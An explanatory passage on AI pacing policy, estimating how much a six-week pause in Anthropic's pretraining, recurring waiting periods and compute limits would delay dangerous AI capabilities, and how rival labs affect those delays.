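A related question is how much the frontier slows if a single lab holds back. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

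The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so at least 93% of the six weeks would be lost. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the two-to-three-day figure is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research, so most of the loss from waiting would disappear even if it had no rivals. Rivals doing similar work may also reduce the loss to the world. Anthropic can go on testing methods, generating data and improving its existing models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, teaches models to solve science problems and write code. That stage can continue on existing models. When the delayed run starts, it can also use whatever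 the researchers have learned in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how a lab with no rivals could lose so little. Suppose the next model will make the lab's research a fraction s faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the lab loses

42 × s / (1 + s) days

A loss of two to three days corresponds to an s of 5% to 8%. The estimate would therefore make sense for a lab working entirely alone if each new model were modestly more useful for research than the last.

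Estimates for other policies also suggest that continued research is the main reason. Lifland expects that waiting 14 days before using each new model for research, throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay is this short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 14-day wait still causes a longer delay than a six-week wait because it recurs with every model.

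Policies that directly restrict research have much larger effects. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. All of these figures come from models whose settings rest partly on judgment, and no one has observed the delays.

Rivals would matter more if a lab stopped research entirely. If a leader is two months ahead and does no research for six weeks, the first arrival of a dangerous capability is delayed by the full six weeks. If it is only three weeks ahead, a rival gets there first and the delay is three weeks. A rival could shorten a delay of two to three days only if it were within days of the leader. If a rival were already level or ahead, Anthropic's delay might not postpone the first arrival at all. The estimate therefore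 probably mostly measures how far the delay sets back Anthropic itself, and it is very weak evidence that rivals duplicate Anthropic's research.

In Gan's model, a much longer pause by one lab might delay its rivals only slightly. If one of his three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. By his formula, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The delay comes entirely from the rivals feeling less pressure, because the pausing lab's discoveries were of no use to them. If the three labs had been sharing everything with no overlap, losing one would have increased the others' time to finish from 12.5 to 14.4 months, even if they had kept their research at 50%.

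A pause can also slow rivals that copy the paused labs, though rivals that discover the same methods independently would keep going. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese labs would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Forecasters could test how much rivals contribute to an estimate like the two to three days by simulating the same six-week delay twice, once for a single lab and once for all labs together. If the two results were about the same, rivals' work would explain almost none of why the estimate is so small.
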